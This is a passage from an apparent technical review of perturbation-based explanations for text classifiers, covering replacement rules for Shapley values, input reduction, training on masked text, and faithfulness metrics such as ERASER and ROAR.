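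Realistic replacements may also be unnecessary when only one word is removed. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and letting BERT replace it lowered it by 0.2 to 5 points. LIME deletes about half of the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues let BERT fill the gaps in LIME's copies, the explanations improved. After the 30 percent of words ranked highest were removed and the classifier was retrained, accuracy fell further with the filled-in version, to 70.8 percent compared with 77.5 percent for ordinary LIME. The filled-in version did not agree better with human annotations, but such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness.

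### Conditional and independent replacement

Whether "hot" should score near zero depends on what the score is for. Someone who reads "air balloons" can guess the missing word, so "hot" adds almost no information to the text, but the classifier might still rely on it. Statisticians have argued about the same problem for years, mostly for tabular data.

Conditional replacement chooses substitutes that fit the words that remain, while independent replacement chooses them without regard to those words. Let $X$ be a random text from the data, $x_S$ the words that stay and $\bar S$ the positions to fill. The two rules give the following values:

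$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

In the second formula, the words for $\bar S$ come from random texts that need not contain $x_S$. Statisticians usually call this independent version "marginal", but input marginalization is a conditional method.

In a hypothetical collection of two-word texts, 2 percent are "Hong Kong", and neither word appears in any other text. A classifier gives the label "Asia" a confidence of 1 if the second word is "Kong" and 0 otherwise, ignoring the first word. With independent replacement, the Shapley values for "Hong Kong" are 0 for "Hong" and 0.98 for "Kong", which accurately describes the classifier. With conditional replacement, each word gets 0.49, because when only "Hong" is kept, the second word is always filled in as "Kong". Leave-one-out with conditional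 replacement would give both words 0, since each can be restored from the other.

The best argument for independent replacement is that it always gives a score of zero to a word the classifier ignores. Conditional replacement can give such a word credit if it is correlated, even imperfectly, with a word the classifier uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model whose output equals the first of two yes-or-no features, while the second feature tends to agree with the first. If they agree 90 percent of the time and both are 1, the conditional Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.2, although the second feature has no effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum for the general objection that conditional replacement confuses association with causation.

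The opposing argument is that independent replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur. To find out what "Kong" contributes, it runs the classifier on texts such as "purple Kong". A second classifier that looks only for "Hong" would give the same answer as the first on every text in the collection, yet independent replacement would produce opposite explanations for the two. Nothing in the training data favoured either classifier, so the difference may be an accident of training. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement in risk management because unrealistic inputs can lead to implausibly large scores for correlated features.

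A supporter of independent replacement can reply that the two classifiers do differ, and that the difference will matter when a text contains "King Kong". So the dispute is partly about whether an explanation should cover texts unlike those in the data.

Conditional replacement has another advantage when one word is a proxy for another. Suppose a program that scores job applications gives lower scores to those containing "netball" and ignores the word "women's", but in the training data "netball" almost always follows "women's". For the phrase "women's netball", independent replacement gives "women's" a score of zero, which might reassure someone checking for sex discrimination. Conditional replacement attributes part of the lower score to "women's". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the same point about redlining, where a harmless-looking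 variable acts as a proxy for a protected one. It concludes that both approaches have serious problems, partly because conditional replacement requires a model of how the features are related.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between conditional and independent replacement depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement gave some credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. In a second test, they set each loan applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Conditional replacement found more of the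 40, because the model had often picked only one gene from a correlated group and ignored the others.

The loan test favours independent replacement, just as deleting words favours leave-one-out, because it changes one feature and leaves the correlated ones alone. But an applicant who wants a different decision from that model needs to know the effect of exactly that kind of change. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends independent replacement for explaining a model and conditional replacement for studying the data. Independent replacement is therefore the better choice in principle for finding which words a text classifier uses. Mask tokens, zero vectors and blocked attention are similar in that the filler doesn't depend on the surrounding words, and they have the same weakness of producing texts that nobody would write.

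*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise: replace features independently, but count only the results that look like real data. This would help with a word like "great", which can appear next to many others. It doesn't change the scores for "Hong Kong", because the only realistic text that contains "Hong" is "Hong Kong", so both words get 0.49 again.

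## Is a model's answer on damaged text evidence about how it reads normal text?

The methods so far all give a classifier texts with something missing and treat its answers as evidence about how it reads the intact text. Feng and colleagues cast doubt on this with a procedure called input reduction. It scores each word by how much the model's confidence depends on it, removes the lowest-scoring word, and repeats both steps on the remaining words for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words left at the end should be the ones the model needed for its prediction.

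DrQA, one of the models tested, answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. In one example, the paragraph explains that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent the money on experiments in Colorado Springs. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", DrQA chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction left the paragraph unchanged and cut the question to the word "did". DrQA gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

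Another model classified whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The model labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction, and it kept that label, with a confidence of 0.706, when only "dancing" was left. On average, input reduction left 1.50 words of the second sentence in this task, 2.27 words of the questions about paragraphs, and 2.30 words of questions about photographs. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classifiers.

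### What people make of the remainders

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They showed the originals to one group of people and the reduced versions to another. They also asked people to choose between each reduced version and one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human score on originals | Human score on reduced versions | Preferred the reduced version to the random one |
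|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about paragraphs | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| Sentence pairs, "follows" | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| Sentence pairs, "neither" | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| Questions about photographs | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The score for paragraphs measures how much the words in a person's answer overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The model's predictions are the same for the original and reduced versions by design, so its accuracy on these examples stayed at 100 percent. People did much worse on most of the reduced versions. The "neither" pairs were an exception, because "neither" is a reasonable answer when only a word or two remains. Except for the photographs, people found the reduced versions about as sensible as random deletions.

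People still scored 31.72 on the reduced questions about paragraphs, presumably because they could read the paragraph and guess. DrQA may also have guessed sensibly when given only the word "did", since a two-sentence paragraph about Astor's money contains few likely answers, but its confidence of 0.91 is hard to justify.

### Overconfidence or a real cue

Feng and colleagues explain the results mainly by overconfidence. Training pushes a model to give the correct label a high probability, but nothing in it lowers the model's confidence on nonsense. Training for too long is known to inflate confidence, so they tested whether it was the cause by repeating the experiment with copies of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies behaved much like the final one.

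In one example, DrQA was given a paragraph stating that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and was asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first, so a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about. DrQA still answered "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9 as more words were removed, down to "Where did practice Super?".

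Here DrQA's answer to the damaged question may be evidence of how it reads the normal one. "Broncos" already had the lowest score in the intact question, which suggests that DrQA hardly used the team's name. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test this without damaging the question. If DrQA still answered "Stanford University", that would confirm that it ignores the name in ordinary questions too.

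Another example shows why results from late in a reduction may not apply to the original text. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement in a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score at the second step. Input reduction then removed "QuickBooks", the word with the lowest score, and "advertisement" immediately became the least important word. Each removal barely changed the prediction but greatly changed the scores of the remaining words. By the time only one or two words remain, input reduction has chosen removals using a long series of these scores, most of them measured on text that nobody would write.

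The search is also biased towards surprising results, because it selects damaged text that keeps the prediction. Suppose a model chose at random among three labels whenever it saw a single word. If the search tried five words, the chance that at least one would keep the original label is $1-(2/3)^5$, or 87 percent. A short remainder is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on those words.

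However, a second model with a different architecture usually makes the same prediction from the remainders. Feng and colleagues tested it on 50 reduced sentence pairs for each of the three labels, and it agreed with the first model 81.3 percent of the time. A model that guessed, or always chose the same label, would have agreed about a third of the time. The two models had probably learned some of the same cues from the data. One likely source, which Feng and colleagues mention, is that the second sentence in this dataset often reveals the label by itself, so a model can learn to do fairly well without using the first.

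If so, input reduction could help find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the task is about. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) uses it this way on two RoBERTa classifiers, one for sentence pairs and one for tweet sentiment. It masks words in an order chosen with Integrated Gradients until the predicted label changes, then collects the last version that kept the label as a candidate shortcut. Each candidate still needs testing in ordinary text. For example, if the word "dancing" pushes the sentence-pair model towards "contradiction", adding it to new, complete sentences should do the same.

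Text left after deletion can also look strange to people but still make sense for the task. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used delta debugging to shorten the worked example in a prompt that asked language models to turn descriptions of programming tasks into logical formulas. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they could remove an average of 65.3 percent of the example's characters without changing the formulas the models produced for two test inputs. The deletions removed ordinary prose and left mostly labels, lists of requirements and formulas. Unlike "did", this remaining text still shows the required format. The test was also easier because Alfageeh and colleagues left the inputs themselves intact.

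### Does unfamiliar input invalidate the result?

A model may do badly on damaged input because the damage removed information it needed, or because it can't handle input of that kind. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier was correct on 76.68 percent of intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But new classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

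Photographs are an extreme case because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a tenth of them can show most of the picture. A text missing 90 percent of its words has usually lost much more. Still, the result means a drop in performance is poor evidence of how much information the missing part contained.

Hase and colleagues reply that this is the wrong question when someone wants to explain one particular model. The model stays the same and only the input changes, so the removal must have caused the change in the output. A model that handled the damaged input better would be a different model, trained on different data.

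An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to defend their argument supports this reply. It has 16 features, all affected by a shared random disturbance, and only four contain information about the label. Replacing the other 12 with a constant quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, but made no difference when a new model was fitted to the altered data. Hooker and colleagues conclude that testing without retraining wrongly makes useless features look important. But a linear model fitted to the original data will normally use the 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model did depend on them, even though a new model could be just as accurate without them.

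Retraining helps to show what information the words contain, which is a separate question from what a given model does with them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanation, but they argue that if its accuracy falls, the original model very likely found the removed features informative too.

### The role of chance

Hase and colleagues nevertheless think that unfamiliar input makes explanations misleading. Someone who sees a high score for "pleasant" will assume that it reflects what the model learned about that word from its training data. But training doesn't determine how a model responds to unfamiliar input. The response depends heavily on the random seed and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and settings, and people don't expect a word's score to reflect these. Hase and colleagues call such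 an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey something other than what people think they convey.

The example of a lone mask token, from the discussion of replacement rules above, is a good test of the argument. Two networks trained with different seeds could agree on every word in the sentiment dictionary and still give "pleasant" very different scores, only because they respond differently to the mask.

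The example is convincing about the size of the score, but both networks rank the words in the same order because each subtracts the same number from every word's confidence. In a longer text, the order can differ between networks, because masking different words produces different damaged texts, and chance can affect a network's response to each one separately.

Two classifiers trained with different seeds may really use different words in ordinary reviews, and a good explanation should show that difference. The general claim that a seed shouldn't influence an explanation is therefore too strong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that equally accurate models can produce contradictory explanations for the same input, and treats this as a problem for explaining models after training. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know what such models have in common, but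 each explanation could still be right about its own model.

Feng and colleagues found that two different architectures agreed on 81.3 percent of the reduced sentence pairs, which would be unlikely if the seed and the prior mostly determined the answers on nonsense. Training data evidently affects how a model responds to damaged text, at least when real words remain. The seed and the prior probably matter more when the text contains a mask token that the model never saw while learning its task.

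An investigator who can train a classifier several times can measure the problem directly by comparing copies trained with different random seeds. If the copies agree on ordinary texts, including texts where one word has been replaced with a sensible alternative, but give very different answers when words are masked, then their scores mostly reflect how each copy happens to handle masks. Investigators can't do this with a model they can only use through another company's interface.

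### Teaching a model to be unsure

Several remedies change the model so that its answers on damaged text become more meaningful. Feng and colleagues took their trained models and trained them further, both to keep giving correct answers on normal examples and to be uncertain about reduced ones. With $\tilde x$ for a reduced text, they maximised

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y.$$

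The first sum rewards a high probability for the correct label. $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when all labels are equally likely. The entropy's weight, $\lambda$, was 0.001 or smaller.

Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, but input reduction now stopped earlier. The average number of words left rose from 2.27 to 4.97 for questions about paragraphs, from 1.50 to 2.20 for sentence pairs and from 2.30 to 2.87 for questions about photographs. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's score on the reduced questions about paragraphs rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Longer questions are easier to answer, but people also preferred these reduced questions to random deletions of the same length 62.75 percent of the time, up from 53.70 percent.

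Feng and colleagues also trained the models to be uncertain about texts with random words missing. This didn't lengthen the remainders, so the improvement depended on training with the examples that input reduction produces. The result is less impressive as a general fix because the models learned to be less confident on the kind of text the test would later search for, which is different from learning to recognise when a text lacks the information needed for an answer.

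The method also seems to do less for other architectures and tasks. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, tested it on four kinds of classifier, including BERT and DistilBERT, with news articles and film reviews. They compared how far confidence fell when they removed the words with the highest gradient scores and when they removed those with the lowest. On average, the two falls differed by only 0.015 for normally trained classifiers and 0.019 for those trained with the entropy term.

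Zhan and colleagues blame the way the models represent text. When they removed "wry", the highest-scoring word in a film review that ends "wry and engrossing", a BERT classifier's internal representation of the review barely changed. They instead propose contrastive training, which moves the representation of a text closer to versions that lack low-scoring words and further from versions that lack high-scoring ones. They report that this raised the average difference to 0.067, although the individual results they list average nearer 0.05.

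If removing high-scoring words affects a classifier's confidence only slightly more than removing low-scoring ones, that doesn't necessarily mean the model is flawed. A sports article usually contains many words about sport, so a classifier can reasonably remain confident after a few are removed. The gradient scores may also be wrong about which words matter, since the gradient is nearly zero when confidence is close to 1. Contrastive training treats the scores as correct and changes the model to fit them. The scores may then describe the new model better, but this isn't evidence that they described the old one.

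The same applies to the entropy term. The original DrQA answered the one-word question "did" with a confidence of 0.91, and later training can't show why. A company that intends to use the retrained model needs an explanation of that model. But retraining doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model already in use made a particular decision, because the retrained model is a different one.

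### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which includes damaged text in the training data. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens and has the same label as the original. A classifier trained this way has learned from data how to respond when most of a text is missing, so its answers on such text should depend less on chance.

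Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The changes ranged from a loss of about 1.5 points on medical evidence to a tiny gain on fact-checking. In the random-removal experiments on sentence pairs, accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Keeping the original label may seem wrong, because removing "not" from "not good" leaves a text that looks positive. Hase and colleagues answer that the model sees a mask where "not" was, so it can learn to allow for what might be missing. Suppose that 80 percent of the training copies with only "good" visible come from positive reviews. The best response to such a copy is then a confidence of 0.8 in "positive". In general, this training pushes the output for a partly masked text towards

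$$f(y \mid x_S) \approx P(y \mid x_S),$$

the probability of the label given only the words that remain. That is a clear meaning for an answer on damaged text, and a much better one than whatever a normally trained model happens to produce.

Counterfactual Training also gives results close to those of conditional replacement, and it has a similar drawback. In the invented collection of two-word texts discussed earlier, a classifier recognised "Hong Kong" as Asian by looking only for "Kong". Leave-one-out described this classifier correctly, because its answer changed only when "Kong" was masked. Counterfactual Training would show the classifier many copies in which only "Hong" is visible and the label is still "Asia", so it would have to learn to use "Hong" as well. Masking either word alone would then leave its answer unchanged, so both words would score 0.

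The new scores correctly describe the new classifier, but the training has changed it so that it can now recognise the label from either word. Accuracy on intact texts wouldn't show this change, because both versions get every text in the collection right. A loss of only 0.7 points is therefore weak evidence that a model still works the same way.

Hase and colleagues don't claim to have removed every influence of chance. They trained their models on copies of the texts with random gaps, but explanation methods don't select gaps at random and may find combinations where the model still behaves oddly. Training on the gaps these methods select could take up to 1,000 times as many model runs. They tried a version that needs fewer runs, using real explanations only in the last pass through the data, but it sometimes left the models about as fragile as normally trained ones.

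### Building the test into the deployed model

Madsen and colleagues developed this idea into "faithfulness measurable models". They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of the tokens, so the model learns to handle anything from a single missing word to a completely masked text. They found no loss of accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on artificial reasoning tasks failed to learn properly.

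Completely masked text is a useful check because we know how well a model should do on it. Only the text's length is left, so the model should be right at least as often as if it always gave the most common label. If 60 percent of reviews are positive, that baseline is 60 percent accuracy. RoBERTa models with ordinary training fell below the baseline, which means the masks were pushing them toward wrong answers. Models trained on masked texts reached it.

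The right accuracy for partly masked texts is unknown, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test. They recorded the model's internal activations on validation texts with random masks, then tested whether its activations on texts masked according to an explanation were unusual. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that a text is in-distribution, because the test can only detect a difference. The test also disagreed with the accuracy check in a few cases, flagging completely masked texts that the models handled well. Madsen and colleagues think this happened because few of the validation texts were completely masked.

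Madsen and colleagues insist on testing the model that people actually use. This avoids the problem of explaining the wrong model, provided the developer adopts the method before deployment. The method doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing classifier and can't retrain it. It also relies on models that already have a mask token, and they leave other language models for future work.

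*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, co-written by Madsen, introduces masking earlier, in pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, learned language by filling in masked tokens, with the masked share varying from none to all of them. A mask therefore meant "no information here" throughout its training. The paper reports average benchmark results within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B doesn't have to be altered after training to be explained, but users get this benefit only if they choose it over other models.

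### Should training decide what counts as faithful?

The same paper builds this approach into its definition of faithfulness, introduced earlier. When someone alters the input, the actual change in the model's output, $\Delta$, must match the change that the explanation's scores predict, $\hat\Delta$, within a chosen tolerance,

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi,$$

and the alterations must be "training-supported", meaning that the developers trained the model on such altered inputs or otherwise prepared it for them.

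Under this definition, no score based on reducing a question to "did" can be faithful for the original DrQA, however well it predicts the model's output. It seems reasonable to exclude results that reflect how the model handles strange inputs more than how it handles ordinary ones. But read strictly, the definition also excludes harmless alterations, such as deleting "truly" from "a truly great film". The result is still an ordinary phrase, which a film-review classifier can handle even if nobody trained it on deletions.

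The definition is also too broad, because it doesn't specify what the model must learn from altered texts. For example, developers could train a classifier to output 0.5 whenever a text contains a mask. If the classifier gives an intact positive review a confidence of 0.95, every word in the review gets a leave-one-out score of 0.45. These scores exactly predict the effect of masking any single word, and the training covered that alteration, so the explanation is faithful under the definition. Yet it gives "great" and "the" the same score, and reveals nothing about how the classifier reads the intact review.

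The entropy term pushes a model somewhat in this direction, since it rewards uncertainty on reduced texts whatever words remain. Counterfactual Training and the method of Madsen and colleagues are better in this respect because they keep the original labels, so the model has to use the remaining words to predict them well.

### Leaving the model alone

Someone who has to explain an existing model can change the damaged text or correct the output instead. *LIME-LLM* (2026) changes the text. Like LIME, it tests many variants of a text, but it uses a language model to rewrite the missing parts so that each variant is fluent. The paper calls probing models with broken text a "fundamental validity problem". It reports rankings 34 to 135 percent better than ordinary LIME's on sentiment, toxicity and grammar tasks, measured by ROC-AUC, a standard score for rankings. The method still explains the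 original model, and tests it on text that it could plausibly receive. But a fluent replacement adds information, so its effect depends on both the old words and the new ones.

Sridhar and colleagues' output correction leaves the original network unchanged. They fit it to the network's own labels rather than the true ones, so the result stays closer to the original model than a retrained network would. The explanation describes the network plus the correction, and they expect people to deploy the two together. Someone explaining past decisions of the uncorrected network would have to show that the correction hardly changes its answers on intact text. The method also needs the label scores, which some commercial interfaces don't provide.

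### When the shortened text is perfectly normal

Even familiar input can mislead us about how a model reads a longer text. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest part of the row that keeps the answer "more 8s" will return a single 8. This input is ordinary, and the answer is correct. But De Cao and colleagues found evidence that the model counts all the 8s and 1s before it decides, so the search discards digits that the model used.

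Hase and colleagues reply that the search was supposed to find digits that are enough for the decision, and it did. If people want to know which digits the model uses, they have to define "uses" and search for that instead. This defence is fair, but it limits what the result can show. A model that counts the digits and a model that looks only at the first digit would both answer "more 8s" for the row 8 1 8 8 1 and for a single 8. They would give different answers for the row 1 8 8, so they can be distinguished without removing any digits.

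## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers don't know the correct explanation of a classifier's decision unless they have planted a cue in the data themselves. Most tests therefore check whether removing the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence and whether keeping only those words preserves it, as should happen if the words matter.

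### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let $S$ be the highlighted tokens, $x_S$ the text with only those tokens, $x_{\bar S}$ the text without them, and $f$ the confidence in the label that the classifier gave to the full text. Then

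$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\bar S}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S).$$

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. The first means that the model's confidence in its prediction drops when the highlighted words are removed, and the second means that it drops little when only those words are kept.

The classifier calls the invented review "dull plot but great acting" positive with a confidence of 0.69. Its confidence is 0.23 without the word "great" and 0.88 with only that word, so an explanation that highlights "great" has a comprehensiveness of 0.46 and a sufficiency of −0.19. An explanation that highlights "dull" scores −0.22 and 0.51, which is much worse on both measures.

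Most methods score every token, so the evaluator must choose how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the results. For the short review, averaging over the top word ("great") and the top two ("great acting") gives a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of −0.21.

The definition of sufficiency gives better scores to explanations that leave out evidence against the label. "Great" alone gets −0.19, which counts as better than the −0.04 for "dull great acting", although the longer explanation includes the main evidence against the label. Searches for small sufficient portions have the same bias.

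Both scores also ignore how large the token scores are and use only their order. A measure called infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Yeh and colleagues, does use the sizes. For word removal it can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\bar R})\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $R$ is a randomly chosen set of words to remove. It is the average squared gap between the fall that the scores predict and the fall that occurs. In the "not bad" example, leave-one-out predicts the removal of either word perfectly but predicts a fall of 4.2 in log-odds when both go, and the real fall is 1. Shapley values are wrong by 1.6 for each single word and exactly right for the pair. If all three removals are equally likely, infidelity is 3.4 for leave-one-out and 1.7 for Shapley values. If the test removes only single words,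 it is 0 and 2.6. So whoever chooses the removals can also choose the winner.

ERASER's results on film reviews compare several ways of scoring words for one classifier:

| | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
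| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed most closely with people, while LIME did best on the two faithfulness scores. DeYoung and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The other rows should be compared with the random row, because deleting random words already lowers the confidence by 0.058. On the same benchmark's yes/no questions about long passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.028, but that classifier was poor at the task, so its confidence may have depended little on the passages. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question and present the scores as a starting point.

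### The test repeats the method

For an explanation that highlights a single word, comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's confidence when that word is removed, which is also the word's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out therefore always finds the best possible one-word explanation by this measure, provided the test and the method use the same replacement rule. This does not show whether the classifier's response to a missing word is a fair guide to how it processes the intact text, because any unusual response to missing words affects both the explanation and its score. Pham and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when leave-one-out and input marginalization each scored better on the test that used its own way of removing words.

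Hase and colleagues reasoned that if a good explanation is one with a good score, one can skip the explanation method and search for a set of words that scores well. They allowed every method the same number of passes through the network, typically 1,000 per explanation, and compared the methods on BERT classifiers for several tasks, with 500 test texts per task.

Random search picks sets of words at random, scores each one, and keeps the best. Parallel local search, which the paper introduced, starts ten searches from random sets. Each search repeatedly tries a similar set it has not tried before and switches to it only if the score improves. Some results follow, as percentages. "Masked training" means the classifier also learned from copies of the texts with most words hidden.

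| | Sufficiency, normal training | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, normal training | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence pairs** | | | | |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| **Yes/no questions** | | | | |
| LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
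| Random search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Parallel local search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and both kinds of training, by up to 21.5 points, though one margin was only 0.07. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of ten. Only parallel local search consistently beat random search.

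The comparison between LIME and random search mainly shows that a method can do well on these scores by optimising them directly, without modelling how the classifier combines words. It doesn't establish that LIME describes these classifiers worse than a thousand guesses do, because random search calculates the score for each guess and keeps the best one, whereas LIME fits a weighted sum without using the score. The searches could also choose a new set of words for each size of explanation, while LIME had to use one ranking for all of them.

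The scores were often worse after masked training, even though classifiers trained this way handled damaged text much better. For random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points, and sufficiency on sentence pairs worsened by about 17. Hase and colleagues explain that a normally trained model's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1, because the model behaves erratically on unfamiliar text and a search can find the cases where this improves the score. They warn against preferring normally trained models just because they look easier to explain.

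This explanation is convincing for sufficiency on sentence pairs. The drop in comprehensiveness may instead reflect a real change in the classifiers, since training on masked text can lead them to use redundant cues, as in the "Hong Kong" example.

### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving a model unfamiliar input. The procedure uses an explanation method to score the features of every training and test example. It then removes the top 10 percent of features from each example, trains new models on the altered data, and measures their accuracy. These steps are repeated with larger shares of features removed. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the explanation method has found informative features.

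Retraining takes considerable computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered image datasets and trained five networks for each setting because training is partly random. On photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) were no better than random removal at finding informative pixels. Two methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

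ROAR is harder to interpret on text because reviews often express the same opinion more than once. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the classifier relies on "great" and the explanation correctly identifies that word, ROAR masks it and trains a new classifier. The new classifier can learn the label from "liked", so accuracy stays high. High accuracy after masking could therefore mean either that the explanation was wrong or that the data contained another cue.

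Their remedy, recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanations after each round of retraining:

1. Mask the top 10 percent of tokens in every text and train a new classifier.
2. Explain the new classifier's decisions. If the method works, "liked" should now score highly.
3. Mask the next 10 percent according to the new scores, keep the earlier masks, and train again.
4. Continue until everything is masked, and compare the accuracy at each step with that after random masking.

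In long medical records labelled for diabetes, only the recursive version could show that gradient scores beat random masking.

To compare methods with one number, they measure the area between two curves. Let $b(r)$ be the performance after masking a random share $r$ of the tokens, and $p(r)$ the performance when the explanation chooses the tokens. The summary score is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

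The denominator is the area a method would get if its first few masks destroyed all the useful information. Suppose that as the share of the input masked rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, accuracy falls from 90 to 80 to 50 percent under random masking, and from 90 to 60 to 50 percent under the explanation's masking. With straight lines between the points, the area between the two curves is 10 and the denominator is 25, so the score is 40 percent. A score near or below zero means the explanation was no better than chance.

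Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa on eight datasets, with five training runs for each setting. Neither the ranking of the methods nor their scores carried over from one case to another:

| | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
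| Artificial reasoning task | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients needs about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient but did worse in half of these cases. Attention scored 29.8 on film reviews with the LSTM, far above the gradient's 3.1, although ERASER's deletion test had ranked attention below the gradient on comprehensiveness. The classifiers differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a general verdict such as "attention is unfaithful" is of little use.

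Masking words before retraining can leak the label. If an explanation marks "bad" as evidence for a negative label, the test masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it visible in positive ones. The retrained classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that such leaks can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

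Recursive ROAR is also impractical for most of the perturbation methods described earlier, because it requires explaining every text in the dataset again at each step. Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider it infeasible for SHAP and hard to apply to very large language models, which are difficult to retrain even once.

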